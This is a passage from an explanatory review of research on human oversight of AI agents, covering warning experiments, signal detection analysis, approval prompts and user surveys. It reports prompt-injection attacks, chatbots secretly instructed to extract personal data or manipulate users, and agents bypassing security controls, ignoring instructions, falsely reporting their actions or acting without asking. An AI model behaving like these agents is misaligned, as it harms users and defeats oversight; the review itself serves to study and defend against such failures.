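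The average of 8.6% and 20% is 14.3%. The two terms in the square brackets are 0.970 and 0.410, and the square of their sum is about 1.91. Dividing by 0.114² gives 147 people per group. Whichever set of group sizes is right, at least two of HAT-Lab's groups were smaller than that. With one answer per person, HAT-Lab's power would have been about 65% with either set.

Three answers from each person give more information than one, but less than single answers from three times as many people. If the answers had been independent, about 107 participants would have reported something at least once, but 85 did. The reports were therefore concentrated among fewer people, some of whom may just be quicker to say that something looks odd.

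The difference between the static notice and the reminder is still unlikely to be chance. Even counting each person only once, a gap that large would occur less than 2% of the time if the warnings were equally effective. The researchers also rank the interrupting alert above the reminder, but the evidence is too weak to support that. With 60 people in each group, the difference between 20% and 25% could easily be chance. Detecting it reliably would take about 1,100 people per group.

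### Confidence and expertise

Before the tasks, 96.4% of participants said they were at least moderately confident of identifying problems in AI output, and 75.9% said they often or always checked it. Confidence made no visible difference to how often they reported a problem. Among participants shown the static notice, more confident people reported a problem in 8.0% of cases and less confident people in 8.9%. That group made only 47 reports, so the analysis could have missed a modest relationship, but the result gives no reason to rely on people's own assessments.

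Trust in the agent seemed to matter more. Participants who said they had little trust in its output reported a problem in 23.2% of cases, compared with 7.0% for the rest. The researchers take this as evidence that a sceptical attitude protects people. But they asked about both trust and noticing in a questionnaire after the task, and someone who has just found a made-up citation will trust the agent less. Trust before the tasks had almost no relationship with noticing in the same analysis (8.2% and 8.3%).

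The study's most surprising claim is that technical experts did worse than other users. Their rates were lower with all three warnings: 6.8% against 9.6% with the static notice, 18.4% against 21.5% with the reminder, and 22.2% against 26.5% with the alert. The combined rates were 12.3% for experts (44 of 357 answers) and 15.2% for everyone else (84 of 552). Even if all the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

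In the programming tasks, no expert noticed the malicious package, compared with 8.1% of other users. The researchers emphasise this gap, but it could be due to chance. The percentages fit groups of 22 experts and 37 others, which would mean that three non-experts and no experts noticed. If expertise made no difference, all three people who noticed would be non-experts 24% of the time.

The results suggest that expertise didn't help much, but they are weaker evidence that it did harm. The comparison by education is somewhat stronger, since people with a master's degree or doctorate reported problems in 4.6% of cases and others in 10.7%. But education was one of ten characteristics the researchers tested, so another study should confirm the result before anyone bases a theory on it.

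### Why the study needed attack-free tasks

Every HAT-Lab participant faced an attack in every task. The researchers also ran attack-free versions of the tasks, but only to compare the output of different models. They therefore can't say how often participants would have answered "yes" or "unsure" about a properly working agent.

*Signal detection theory* deals with this problem by using two rates. The *hit rate* is the share of attacks that people report. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of clean cases that they also report as suspicious. The theory combines them into a measure of how well people tell the two apart:

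d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.25) is about −0.67. If people report an attack equally often in attacked and clean cases, d′ is 0 and their reports contain no information about whether an attack occurred.

The hit rates below come from HAT-Lab, while the false-alarm rates are invented.

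| Situation | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static notice | 8.6% | 3% | 0.5 |
| Alert that makes people suspicious of everything | 25% | 12% | 0.5 |
| Alert that helps people recognise attacks | 25% | 3% | 1.2 |

An alert could therefore nearly triple the hit rate without making anyone better at recognising attacks, simply by lowering the *criterion*, the amount of evidence people want before they report something. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies signal detection theory to tests of how well people check AI work, warns that a test that scores only hits rewards people for being suspicious.

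False alarms also matter because most tasks involve no attack. In the earlier example, users gave the email assistant a million tasks a year, and attackers compromised five of them. If users behaved as in the table's second row, they would report something odd in about 120,000 clean tasks and in one or two of the compromised ones. Most people would soon stop taking their own suspicions seriously.

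Some of the reports in HAT-Lab may have been false alarms. The email attack deleted both the attacker's message and the agent's reply, yet participants with the static notice reported a problem in 9.3% of cases. The rate was 6.3% for the cover letter, where the odd spelling was visible. Each figure represents only a handful of people, so the difference means little, but it is hard to see what the email users could have noticed. Correct descriptions of an attack are less likely to be lucky guesses than reports of a problem are. The true rate of noticing with the static notice may therefore lie between 2.7% and 8.6%.

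Other experiments have measured both detection and false-alarm rates. *EduPanel* (2026) reports a test in which education experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They often did not act on the errors they found, and changed their own ratings in 21% of the cases with a planted error and 17% of those without.

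Tests of phishing (fraudulent emails meant to trick the recipient) commonly mix in real messages for the same reason. *It's the deceiver and the receiver* used twenty phishing messages and twenty real ones. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* scored 40 emails with d′, but told participants in advance that some were phishing. Its score is therefore a clean measure of how well people can recognise an attack when they are looking for one, but not of whether they would look without being told.

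The proportion of attacks also matters, because people who rarely see a target become less ready to report one. In the experiment in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people searching images found 58% of targets when half of the images contained one, but only 40% when a tenth did. Their false alarms also fell, from 2% to 0.4%. Calculated from these averages, d′ was about 2.3 in the first case and 2.4 in the second, so people had become more reluctant to report targets but no worse at telling them from other objects. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes the same shift in research on baggage screening and adds that people look at fewer objects when targets are rare.

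An agent's user might complete thousands of clean tasks before the first attack. HAT-Lab's participants faced three attacks in under half an hour, which probably made them more likely to notice than users in ordinary life. A better experiment would give each participant mostly clean tasks and compare the answers for the same task with and without an attack. It would need many more people, because each would face fewer attacks.

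Another solution is to include a control group that uses a harmless chatbot. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to either an ordinary chatbot or one with secret instructions to collect personal details. One malicious version asked for details openly, another first did something useful for the user, and a third offered sympathy and stories about other people's experiences.

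All three malicious versions obtained more personal information than the ordinary one. People who used the two blunter versions rated the risk to their privacy higher and more often said that they had given false details. The sympathetic chatbot obtained less than these two, but its users reported lying as rarely as users of the ordinary chatbot and trusted it about as much. Zhan and colleagues needed the control group to show that the sympathetic version aroused so little suspicion. Users of the ordinary chatbot may have reported less lying partly because it rarely asked for anything they would want to lie about.

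### Warnings that change what people do

HAT-Lab's researchers conclude that a warning should interrupt the user and be easy to check. The alert raised the rate of reported problems from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches, where participants could reread the letter or open the sources. It raised the rate to only 15% for the taxi fares and the email. The researchers attribute this to the effort of checking, which is plausible, but the evidence may also have been missing from the screen. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between an overseer having access to a sign of trouble and detecting it, and a better warning helps only if the overseer has that access.

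Participants who saw reminders or alerts and still missed the attack often said that their trust in AI had increased. One said that the alerts had "improved my overall sense of safety". A warning could make people less careful with the next task if they read it as proof of good protection.

What participants report noticing can also miss a warning's effect entirely. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. The chatbot tried to manipulate them at ten fixed points in 28 turns. For example, it might flatter them before making a suggestion, or describe one of two hotels much more warmly. Participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative. A separate program monitored the conversation. In two of the five groups, an animated dog barked and displayed a warning when the program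 detected manipulation. The study tests the same kind of warning and includes a group that had none, although the manipulation isn't an attack by an outsider.

| Group (30 people each) | Followed the chatbot's suggestion | Flagged the manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alert that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
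| Alert that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

The dismissable alert was the only intervention that clearly reduced how often people followed the manipulative suggestions, but it barely changed how often they flagged them. If the experiment had measured only noticing, the alert would have looked useless. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that the alert with a written reply would work best, but it did no better than the dismissable one. With 30 people per group, the experiment can't show that it was worse.

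The reduction might partly reflect general suspicion, as the alert may have made people reject good advice too. The published rate doesn't rule this out because it covers only the manipulative choices, and not those the chatbot offered at harmless points in the conversation. In the group with no warning, half of the participants chose a hotel that was more expensive and had lower ratings than the alternative, compared with 13% of those who saw the dismissable alert. This result is easier to interpret because people who resisted the chatbot made a better choice, whatever their reasons.

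The alerts worked even though they were often wrong. In the group that could dismiss them, the program caught about 8.7 of the ten planned manipulations and raised about four other alerts, so nearly a third of its alerts came where the researchers had planned no manipulation. People might not tolerate that for long. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews phishing research, including an experiment that varied four features of warnings. Accuracy had the most influence, and more accurate warnings helped people catch more phishing emails with fewer false alarms. In another experiment in the review, rewards for reporting phishing raised both correct detections and false alarms, and punishments lowered both, as one would expect if incentives mainly change how suspicious an email must seem before people report it.

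HAT-Lab gives no false-alarm rate for its alert, which was supposed to appear only when the output was suspicious. A real detector would miss some attacks and interrupt a lot of legitimate work, so the 25% is probably optimistic for a product with the same alert, even if its users were just as attentive.

### Realism and deception

All of HAT-Lab's participants rated the tasks at least moderately realistic, which suggests the software was convincing but doesn't show that they behaved as they would at work. The candidates, patients and emails were invented, so a mistake had no real consequences for the participant. Prolific also gives its users a reason to finish tasks as instructed, since many studies, including HAT-Lab, accept only people whose past work researchers have nearly always approved. Participants might have seen challenging the software as a distraction from what the researchers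 were paying them to do.

Participants may also have trusted the agents because a research team had provided them. Someone who wouldn't let an unfamiliar program read their own inbox has little reason to worry about a simulated inbox on a university's platform. This would make participants less likely to notice a compromised agent than they would be in real life, while the preliminary questions, repeated warnings and three attacks in a row would make them more likely to notice. Nobody has measured these effects separately, so it isn't clear whether the 8.6% is too high or too low for ordinary users.

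Zhan and colleagues found some evidence that people bring their usual caution into a study. They compared the answers of 41 participants who admitted giving the chatbot false details with their Prolific records, and confirmed that 40 had done so. These participants hid facts such as their age from the chatbot even though the researchers could already see those facts on Prolific. They seem to have treated the chatbot as separate from the research team. However, their own information was at stake, whereas HAT-Lab used invented inboxes.

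Researchers can make experiments more realistic by using people's own work or by attaching consequences to mistakes. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) observed how professional software developers in a laboratory dealt with insecure code from a poisoned assistant. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest running their monitor as a browser extension during people's own conversations, where decisions have real consequences. A study of attacks would have to be more careful, since researchers should not plant a working attack in someone's real mailbox. One compromise would be to give participants a bonus that shrinks when they miss an attack, so that they risk real money but can lose only a limited amount.

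Participants can't fully consent in advance to attacks that are hidden from them, so researchers usually get approval from an ethics board, keep the possible harm small, and explain everything at the end (*debriefing*). HAT-Lab did all three. *Is It Real?* (2026) told 26 people that they were evaluating helpful applications for a mixed-reality headset, then revealed during debriefing that the applications had been attacking them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) also used its debriefing to disclose the hidden incentive behind a manipulative agent's advice.

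More realistic studies need stronger safeguards. Participants in Zhan and colleagues' study revealed real facts about themselves, sometimes including their health or income, so the researchers ran the chatbots on their university's own computers instead of sending the conversations to an AI company. They also let participants withdraw their data after learning the study's purpose. HAT-Lab used invented data, which avoided most of this risk but gave participants less to protect.

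Some laboratories restrict deception even when the immediate harm is small. The *No deception policy* (2020) of COBE Lab, at Aarhus University in Denmark, lets researchers use the laboratory for a study that can't avoid deception only if they pass an ethics review, recruit their own participants, and state on the consent form that the laboratory's policy on human subjects doesn't cover them.

Such rules help protect later research as well as the participants. People who have been deceived in one study may look for deception in the next, and online participants often take part in hundreds of studies. Zhan and colleagues accepted only people who had completed at least 500 tasks on Prolific. Some of them had probably taken part in a deceptive study before and may have been more suspicious than the ordinary users they were meant to represent.

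## What users add when they supervise an agent

HAT-Lab asked participants about problems only after the agent had finished. Many products let users step in earlier, either by watching the agent work or by approving its actions. Researchers study how people use these opportunities by counting interventions and approvals, timing how long people spend checking, and counting the errors they miss. Only the count of missed errors can be used to estimate the share of problems people stop, and only when the total number of errors is known. The other measures mostly track effort, which can be high even when people catch few errors.

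### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Many websites use *dark patterns*, designs that steer visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built imitation shopping, social media and video sites with 16 such designs, one per task. The designs work against the user, and several expose personal data, but this was not prompt injection because none of the sites contained instructions aimed at an agent.

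In the first phase, six agents did the tasks without a supervisor. Agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each fell for six of the 16 designs. Two of them mentioned a pre-ticked data-sharing box in their written reasoning and left it ticked. OpenAI's Operator, which controls a web browser, did best, avoiding 11 designs and stopping to ask the user about the other five.

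In the second phase, 22 people each did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising Operator. They didn't know that the study was about manipulation. When supervising, they watched a recording of Operator doing the task. They could pause the recording, or skip the task if they disagreed with what Operator was doing. Letting the recording play counted as approval.

| Design | Fell for it alone | Fell for it while supervising |
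|---|---|---|
| Pre-ticked box | 67% | 20% |
| Confusingly worded question | 55% | 18% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 75% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 60% | 75% |
| Disguised information | 80% | 67% |
| Average of the other 11 designs | 10% | 2% |
| Average of all 16 designs | 28% | 15% |

Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in ten, no change in four and a worse result in two. Only 10 to 12 people faced each design in each condition, so the individual rates are rough. For example, the registration rates of 60% and 75% are consistent with 6 of 10 people and 9 of 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall improvement is more likely to be real.

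The experiment compares a supervised agent with a person working alone, so it doesn't isolate what the supervisor added. Operator had avoided 11 of the designs by itself, so supervisors had little to do there. They mattered on the five designs in the table's first rows, which appear to involve personal data or terms of service and where Operator had stopped to ask. If Operator would have fallen for all five without a supervisor, supervision cut the rate at which it fell for them from 100% to 46%. That is a large reduction, but supervisors still got nearly half of the agent's hardest decisions wrong.

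Some of the protection came from participants abandoning tasks. They often did this when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, and it counted as avoiding the design even if they hadn't spotted the design. The owner of the email assistant could stay safe the same way, by cancelling every job that looked odd, but would then have to do more of the work.

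Supervision also seemed to narrow people's attention. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks and 59% of tasks they did alone. That difference could be chance, but several participants said they had looked only at the product the agent chose. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and the moving web page, and 13 said they had to guess why the agent was doing something.

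### Checks that miss the fault

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without much thought. Some had done so deliberately because the task was unimportant. Others realised only when something went wrong. One said that a citation to a non-existent article had "snapped me out of it".

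The researchers then had 36 people use a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible test in two, and had a *silent defect*, a fault that the visible tests didn't detect, in the other two. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. The defects were ordinary programming mistakes, so the results concern oversight in general rather than security.

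Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had made some effort to check.

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
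| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Users fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Counting any extra check as supervision would give a supervision rate of 92%, even though most of the defects got through.

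Time is a somewhat better indicator. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. But the longer time includes fixing the defect, so it doesn't follow that slower checking would have caught more. Skill seemed to help, unlike in HAT-Lab. The six beginners fixed 17% of the defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, although both groups were small.

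A visible failure may make people more alert for a short time. When a silent defect came in the next task, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%), but when a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). If their alertness had simply worn off, the rate should have fallen only to about 39%, the rate when the silent defect came before the visible failure. Differences between the tasks, or chance, probably explain part of the drop, especially since the 9% figure comes from only six people.

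Better displays don't necessarily help users judge an agent's work more accurately. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each with an agent that browses the web and lists its steps. In the first, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to a shopping basket that held only two. In the last, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but didn't make their judgements noticeably more accurate. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. The study may have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy.

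Changing when people get involved may help more. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people did not improve as much at stopping those that still occurred. In the email example, a plan-based design would reduce compromises more than it would raise the share that people stop.

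### What a success score leaves out

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people who were new to agents use Operator or Manus, a similar product. Participants thought aloud as they worked on two tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides, with 20 minutes for each. They mostly completed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be easy. Average scores on a standard usability questionnaire ranged from about 70 to 91 out of 100.

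The observations were less favourable. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users didn't realise anything had failed. Some blamed the security settings on their own computers. When Operator showed a "Take Over" button so that users could sign in to a slide-making website, others thought they had to make the slides themselves. Agents sometimes made slides by writing code, which some participants couldn't follow.

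These are usability problems, and the study included no attacks. They still matter for security, because someone who can't tell a frozen agent from a working one will probably struggle to recognise a hijacked one. Signing in, which some participants didn't want to do, also gives the agent access to an account. A completion rate would not have measured any of this confusion.

### Failures that users know about

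In experiments, researchers choose which failures to study, but Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, drew theirs from 163,487 Reddit posts in communities that discuss AI agents. They sorted the ways agents had departed from their users' expectations into 23 categories. A language model then found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 of the posts. The most common were continuing to run without making progress (15.4%) and ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%).

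Two of the categories directly concern security or privacy. Exposure of information made up 2.5% of the failures, and bypassing a security control made up 1.3%. Most of the others concern oversight in general, though some could have security consequences. For example, 4.2% involved taking a consequential action without asking. Only 1.2% involved asking unnecessarily, but people may be less likely to post about an extra prompt than about a deleted file.

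Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom read short scenarios for five of the categories. Five of the 17 people asked about security controls had seen an agent bypass one, and one of the 14 asked about information exposure had experienced it. Participants rated these two failures as the most severe. Across all 23 categories, they expected more severe failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61), so the low counts are weak evidence that these failures are rare. The sample is also small enough that the true share behind the one in 14 could be up to about a third.

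The ratings are opinions about how noticeable a failure would be, so they aren't detection rates. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice, but people can only report failures they noticed. Memory also limits what they report. The survey opened by asking for an example of a failure, and participants' answers covered only 14 of the 23 categories. After they read the scenarios, every category had some participants who said they had experienced it.

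### What a 97% approval rate can't show

Companies can directly observe when users approve an agent's actions. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97% and suggested that many users were approving by reflex.

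That may be true, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to show it. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful. A user who reads every request carefully and refuses only the harmful ones will approve 99.9% of them, and a user who reads nothing will approve 100%. Actual users approve a smaller share than either, so if harmful requests are that rare, most refusals must have other causes, such as a command the user thought unnecessary.

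The approval rate also depends on which requests reach the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that running commands in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment, reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. If a user would approve 970 of 1,000 requests (97%), and a sandbox removes 840 harmless ones that the user would have approved, the user approves 130 of the remaining 160 (81%). The rate drops by 16 percentage points even though the user is no more careful. For the same reason, the rise from 93% to 97% doesn't show that users became more careless.

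Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything by habit. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, without seeing any danger in it.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was about the same among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) as among the rest (67%). For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Another survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), found that 42.1% of software practitioners sometimes cut short or skipped reading an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. These answers suggest that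 careless approval is common, but they don't show how often it lets something harmful through.

Researchers have to plant harmful requests to find out whether users catch them. Anthropic commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in an artificial environment. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. This result concerns security, although the study didn't involve an attacker.

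The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the drop may also arise because people who approve without reading get through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the timing at random. It also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, which a signal detection analysis would require. As a rough comparison, Claude Code users refuse 3% of all prompts, only slightly below the testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands late in a session.

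Anthropic was using the test to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the check allowed. Requiring approval from both the check and a tester would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers may have cared less than real users because they were not protecting their own files, but they would have had to refuse commands much more often to add much to the check.

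### A last check or a transfer of responsibility

Defenders of approval prompts argue that some actions are too consequential for an agent to take alone. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that high-impact actions generally need a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for agents to pause before consequential actions and resume only after a person has made an explicit, recorded decision.

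The best argument for this view is that users know what they meant. In March, Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond its instructions, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who reads the request can tell immediately whether they agreed to the action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

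Critics reply that a prompt can make users responsible for something they can't judge. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a good approver would need to know the task as an expert does, foresee side effects and keep track of everything the agent has done, and current interfaces don't support this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. The user had allowed actions without a prompt in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31. For example, a request to run a program called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the program contains.

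If a user clicks "approve" and the agent deletes their files, there is a record that they consented. Tang and colleagues therefore want rules that specify in advance whether developers or the companies deploying agents are liable. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends that organisations assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene.

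Both sides are probably right about different prompts. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the email assistant handles 1,000,000 tasks a year and attackers compromise it five times. If it asked for approval once per task and owners refused harmful requests as often as Anthropic's testers did, a million prompts would stop 0.7 compromises a year. Suppose instead that it asked only before emailing an address the owner had never used, and that this happened in one task in 100. It would then show 10,000 prompts a year, and all five attacks would still trigger one if the attacker used a new address. Owners would also be well placed to say whether they meant to write to that person. They would probably refuse more of the attacks than under the first design, though an experiment would have to show how many more.

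Attackers can adapt to this design too. In work cited by the *Singapore Consensus*, Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear users down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. The commands in Anthropic's test were clearly dangerous to anyone who read them, so the refusal rate could be even lower than 13.6% when attackers use these tactics.

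## What surveys, interviews and chat records show about users

How often an assistant is exposed to attacks in ordinary use depends partly on what its owner gives it to read and which accounts they connect to it. Experiments can't show these habits because researchers choose the tasks, so researchers also use surveys, interviews and records of real chats. A survey of a well-chosen sample can estimate how many people hold a belief or say they do something, and interviews can reveal their reasons. Chat records show what people typed, but usually not what they believed or what they did after reading the reply.

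### Risky habits among British users

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed UK adults on Prolific in June and July 2024. They first asked 3,270 people how often they used chatbots. This group closely matched the adult population in age, gender and ethnicity, and Grosse and Ebert report no weighting. In this group, 1,166 people (35.7%) used chatbots at least once a week, and 1,043 of them completed the main survey. Removing those who answered too fast, failed a quality check or turned out not to use chatbots left 906. The main findings describe either all 906 regular users or the subgroups who used chatbots at work (601) and in their free time (763).

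| What people reported | Number | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded content they had not created, at work | 236 | 601 | 39.3% |
| Same, in free time | 266 | 763 | 34.9% |
| Gave the chatbot access to another program, at work | 142 | 601 | 23.6% |
| Same, in free time | 119 | 763 | 15.6% |
| Did both, at work | 72 | 601 | 12.0% |
| Did both, in free time | 63 | 763 | 8.3% |
| Tried to get something the chatbot had refused | 231 | 906 | 25.5% |
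| Didn't know whether the company trains on their inputs | 487 | 906 | 53.8% |
| Didn't know whether they could opt out | 693 | 906 | 76.5% |

The finding that about a third of regular users act in ways attackers could exploit is based on the first two rows. Participants answered yes if they loaded material such as documents or images from the internet, nearly all of which is presumably harmless. An injection can usually do more damage when the chatbot can also act, so the number of people who both loaded such material and let a chatbot act is a better estimate of how many users an attack could seriously harm. Between 72 and 135 people did both at work, in their free time or in both settings, depending on how far the work and free-time groups overlap. That is 8% to 15% of regular users, or roughly 3% to 5% of UK adults. Some of them may have loaded documents into one chatbot and connected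 their calendar to another. Only about 6% in either setting had connected their email, though the share has probably grown since 2024.

Grosse and Ebert's figure for jailbreaking probably overstates how many people tried to obtain something the developer had really forbidden. Of the 351 people who said a chatbot had intentionally refused them a task, 231, or about two thirds, said they had tried to get the refused output. The paper gives the share of participants who tried as a fourth, 27% and 28% in different places, because 231 is 25.5% of all 906 participants but 27.7% of the 834 whose answers about refusals it reports. Rephrasing a harmless request would count as trying, and one participant explained that the chatbot had misunderstood the original input. Grosse and Ebert didn't ask whether anyone succeeded. People gave entertainment, curiosity about the limits and wanting the information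 as reasons about equally often.

When asked whether the company used their inputs to build new versions, 53.8% of respondents didn't know and 10.5% said it didn't. Some of those who said it didn't may have been right, because some services let people opt out of training. The margin of error for the 53.8% is about three percentage points, but that accounts only for chance variation. Including the 260 regular users who dropped out or were excluded would lower the share who didn't know to 42% if all of them had known the answer, or raise it to 64% if none had.

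In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* from June 2026, 53% of respondents didn't know, or weren't sure, that companies use chats for training, which suggests that the problem has continued. CyberInsider reports a sample of 1,944 US adults from an online panel. DuckDuckGo markets its chatbot service as private, so it has an interest in the result. The two surveys also asked different questions in different countries, so they can't show whether awareness has changed.

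### What American users say about privacy

Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026), in *From Awareness to Practice*, surveyed 267 US chatbot users recruited through social media and acquaintances. About 61% were under 35 and 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, so the survey's percentages don't reliably represent Americans in general.

Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 2.30 for feeling well informed about a chatbot's privacy practices before using it, 2.38 for reviewing its privacy policy or terms, and 1.98 for confidence that chatbots handle personal data securely and responsibly. About 61% were uncomfortable sharing personal information with a chatbot. While 41% said they were likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation, nobody checked how many did.

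Participants also ticked the kinds of information they would hesitate to share. Most ticked credit card numbers (94.8%), social security numbers (91.4%) and medical information (70.0%). On a second list, 35.3% ticked their favourite family member and 5.3% their favourite snack. The description of the questionnaire indicates that these ticks also marked hesitation, which would mean that participants were less willing to share information about relationships, but Gumusel and colleagues interpret the result as greater willingness.

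### What 21 interviews can establish

Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, interviewed 21 people about how they chose and used AI tools. The study's advertisement didn't mention security or privacy, and the interviewers let people describe the tools' benefits and their own worries in general terms before asking about either subject. Seven participants brought up security or privacy unprompted when explaining how they chose a tool.

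Popularity had influenced 14 of the 21 participants, and ten of those took it as a sign of better protection. One reasoned that if he had a problem with a service as big as ChatGPT, "everybody else will have a problem, too." This reasoning has some merit, since a large company attracts more scrutiny. But popularity is little indication of how long the company keeps chats or who can read them, and attackers like popular services too. A survey with a fixed list of reasons might have recorded "popularity" without showing that people inferred safety from it.

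Of the 15 participants who had consulted official documents, 13 had only skimmed them and two had asked an AI tool for a summary. One woman had cut back on ChatGPT after hearing that people's chats appeared in Google searches. She called it a leak, although the users had ticked a box that made their chats discoverable. Others doubted that privacy settings did anything. One man had no way to tell whether ChatGPT had disregarded his earlier sessions when he told it to.

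Twenty of the participants then sketched the screens they would like to see. All twenty included a fixed display, such as a privacy label, and eight wanted a way to ask questions or open further details. Eight suggested that users should see an explanation of the consequences before a change to a consent setting takes effect. Cao and colleagues present these as preferences that still need testing. People who approve an agent's actions without reading might well dismiss an explanation too.

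Even a fairly small number of interviews is likely to reveal a common misunderstanding. By the same formula as for repeated attack attempts, 21 interviews with randomly chosen users have an 89% chance of revealing a belief held by one user in ten and a 35% chance of revealing one held by one in fifty, if everyone who holds the belief mentions it. Cao and colleagues stopped hearing new ideas at the seventeenth interview and did four more to check. This is weak evidence that they had heard everything, because four interviews have a 41% chance of missing a belief held by one user in five.

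Estimating how common the belief about popularity is would take far more than 21 participants. Ten out of 21 is 48%, but even for a random sample the 95% confidence interval would run from about 28% to 68%. This sample wasn't random. More than half the participants were aged 45 to 54, none was under 25, and 18 used their main tool every day. The interviewers also didn't ask everyone about this belief, so some of the other 11 might have shared it.

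The next step would be a survey question based on the interviews, such as whether people think a more popular chatbot protects their data better. Some misunderstandings are easier to score because they can be checked against a right answer. For example, Cao and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who used ChatGPT for mental health support assumed that it complied with HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

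### The security questions people type

In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for security and privacy questions in WildChat, a public collection of chats. The Allen Institute for AI collected the chats by offering free chatbots to people who agreed to share their conversations. Kim and colleagues removed conversations flagged as toxic, non-English text, duplicates, very long texts and prompts with familiar jailbreak openings, which left 1.7 million prompts. Of these, 14,727 (about 0.9%) were classified as concerning security or privacy by a vote of three models.

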